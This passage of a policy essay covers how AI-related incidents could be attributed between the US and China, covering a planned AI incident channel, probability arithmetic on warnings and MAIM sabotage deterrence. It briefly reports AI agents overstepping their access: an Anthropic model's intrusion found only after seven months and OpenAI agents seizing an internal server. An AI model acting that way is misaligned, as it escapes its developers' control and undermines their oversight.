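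A government that holds the capability may also decide whether to investigate its use. Independent reporting has tied Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally accepted responsibility. The United States never prosecuted anyone for the sabotage. It did prosecute a retired general, James Cartwright, for lying to the FBI during an inquiry into who had told reporters about it. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and President Obama later pardoned him. Governments can investigate their own staff when the suspect seems to have acted against orders, as the anthrax case showed. But a foreign victim of an operation ordered by an American agency could not count on American prosecutors to subpoena an American company's logs.

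### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The worst mistake would be to blame a nuclear power for something it had not done. If an unjustified attack on China is 999 times as bad as leaving China unpunished, then by the earlier arithmetic the United States should be 99.9% sure before it acts. Cutting the list from five suspects to two divides the evidence needed by four, but raising the standard from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by about 53. A short list therefore helps little when a mistake would be most dangerous. With only two suspects, each power may also be tempted to assume that anything it did not do was the other's work.

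At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November.

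The US and China have begun talks, but their AI incident channel seems to be mostly a plan so far. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also describes it as a plan. After Trump and Xi met again in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. By late November, neither government had announced using the channel.

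A working channel for warnings could help with attribution, because a prompt warning is evidence of an accident. Suppose an American agency finds a Chinese agent in a power company's network and thinks a deliberate attack is as likely as an accident. If China would warn of 80% of its accidents and send a false warning after 10% of its attacks, a warning lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to 11%, and silence raises it to 82%.

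A government's silence is informative only if it knows what its companies' agents are doing. If developers miss most of their own accidents, and China could therefore warn of only 20% of them, its silence raises the probability of an attack to just 53%. Anthropic took seven months to find one intrusion by its own model, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the US and Chinese governments may not receive the AI safety warnings they would be promising to pass on to each other. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and the voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House sets no deadlines for reporting. The main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British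 counterpart. The Chinese government has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think great powers can deter each other from building the most dangerous AI, rather than from using it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with a monopoly on AI far beyond human ability might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop any state that seeks such a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

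The threat rises in steps. Rivals would start by spying on the project, and could then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that states already face this threat, whether or not they have announced a policy. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest that states explain the steps in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

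MAIM requires little forensic work after an attack, but it does require a state to detect a rival's bid for AI dominance in time to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is difficult. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but these are poor guides to progress in algorithms. A breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to react, or at scattered sites. Spying intensive enough to detect one could also provoke the rival. A state that is unsure may miss a real bid or sabotage a harmless project. These errors correspond to missed detections and false alarms after an attack. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, adds that threats of preventive attack could make a crisis less stable.

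Inspections would reduce the uncertainty. MAIM's supporters can also fairly argue that a state needn't be certain of sabotage to be wary of it. A government that has spent tens of billions on a data centre might be cautious if it faced a 20% risk of losing it. But the threat works only if the builder thinks its rival can see the project and would act on what it saw.

Sabotage also has its own attribution problem. If it looks like an ordinary fault, it delays the project but warns nobody. Stuxnet, for example, could not have deterred Iran while Iran mistook the damage for poor engineering. If the sabotage is obvious, the target gets the warning but also knows whom to retaliate against, and because so few states are capable of it, the target might not wait for proof.

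The accidents of 2026 make attribution harder. In one, OpenAI's own agents took control of an internal server. If staff had been expecting Chinese sabotage that week, the intrusion would have looked much like it. A rival that wanted to send a deliberate warning might have to tell the target privately that it was responsible, because the target could mistake the warning for an accident.
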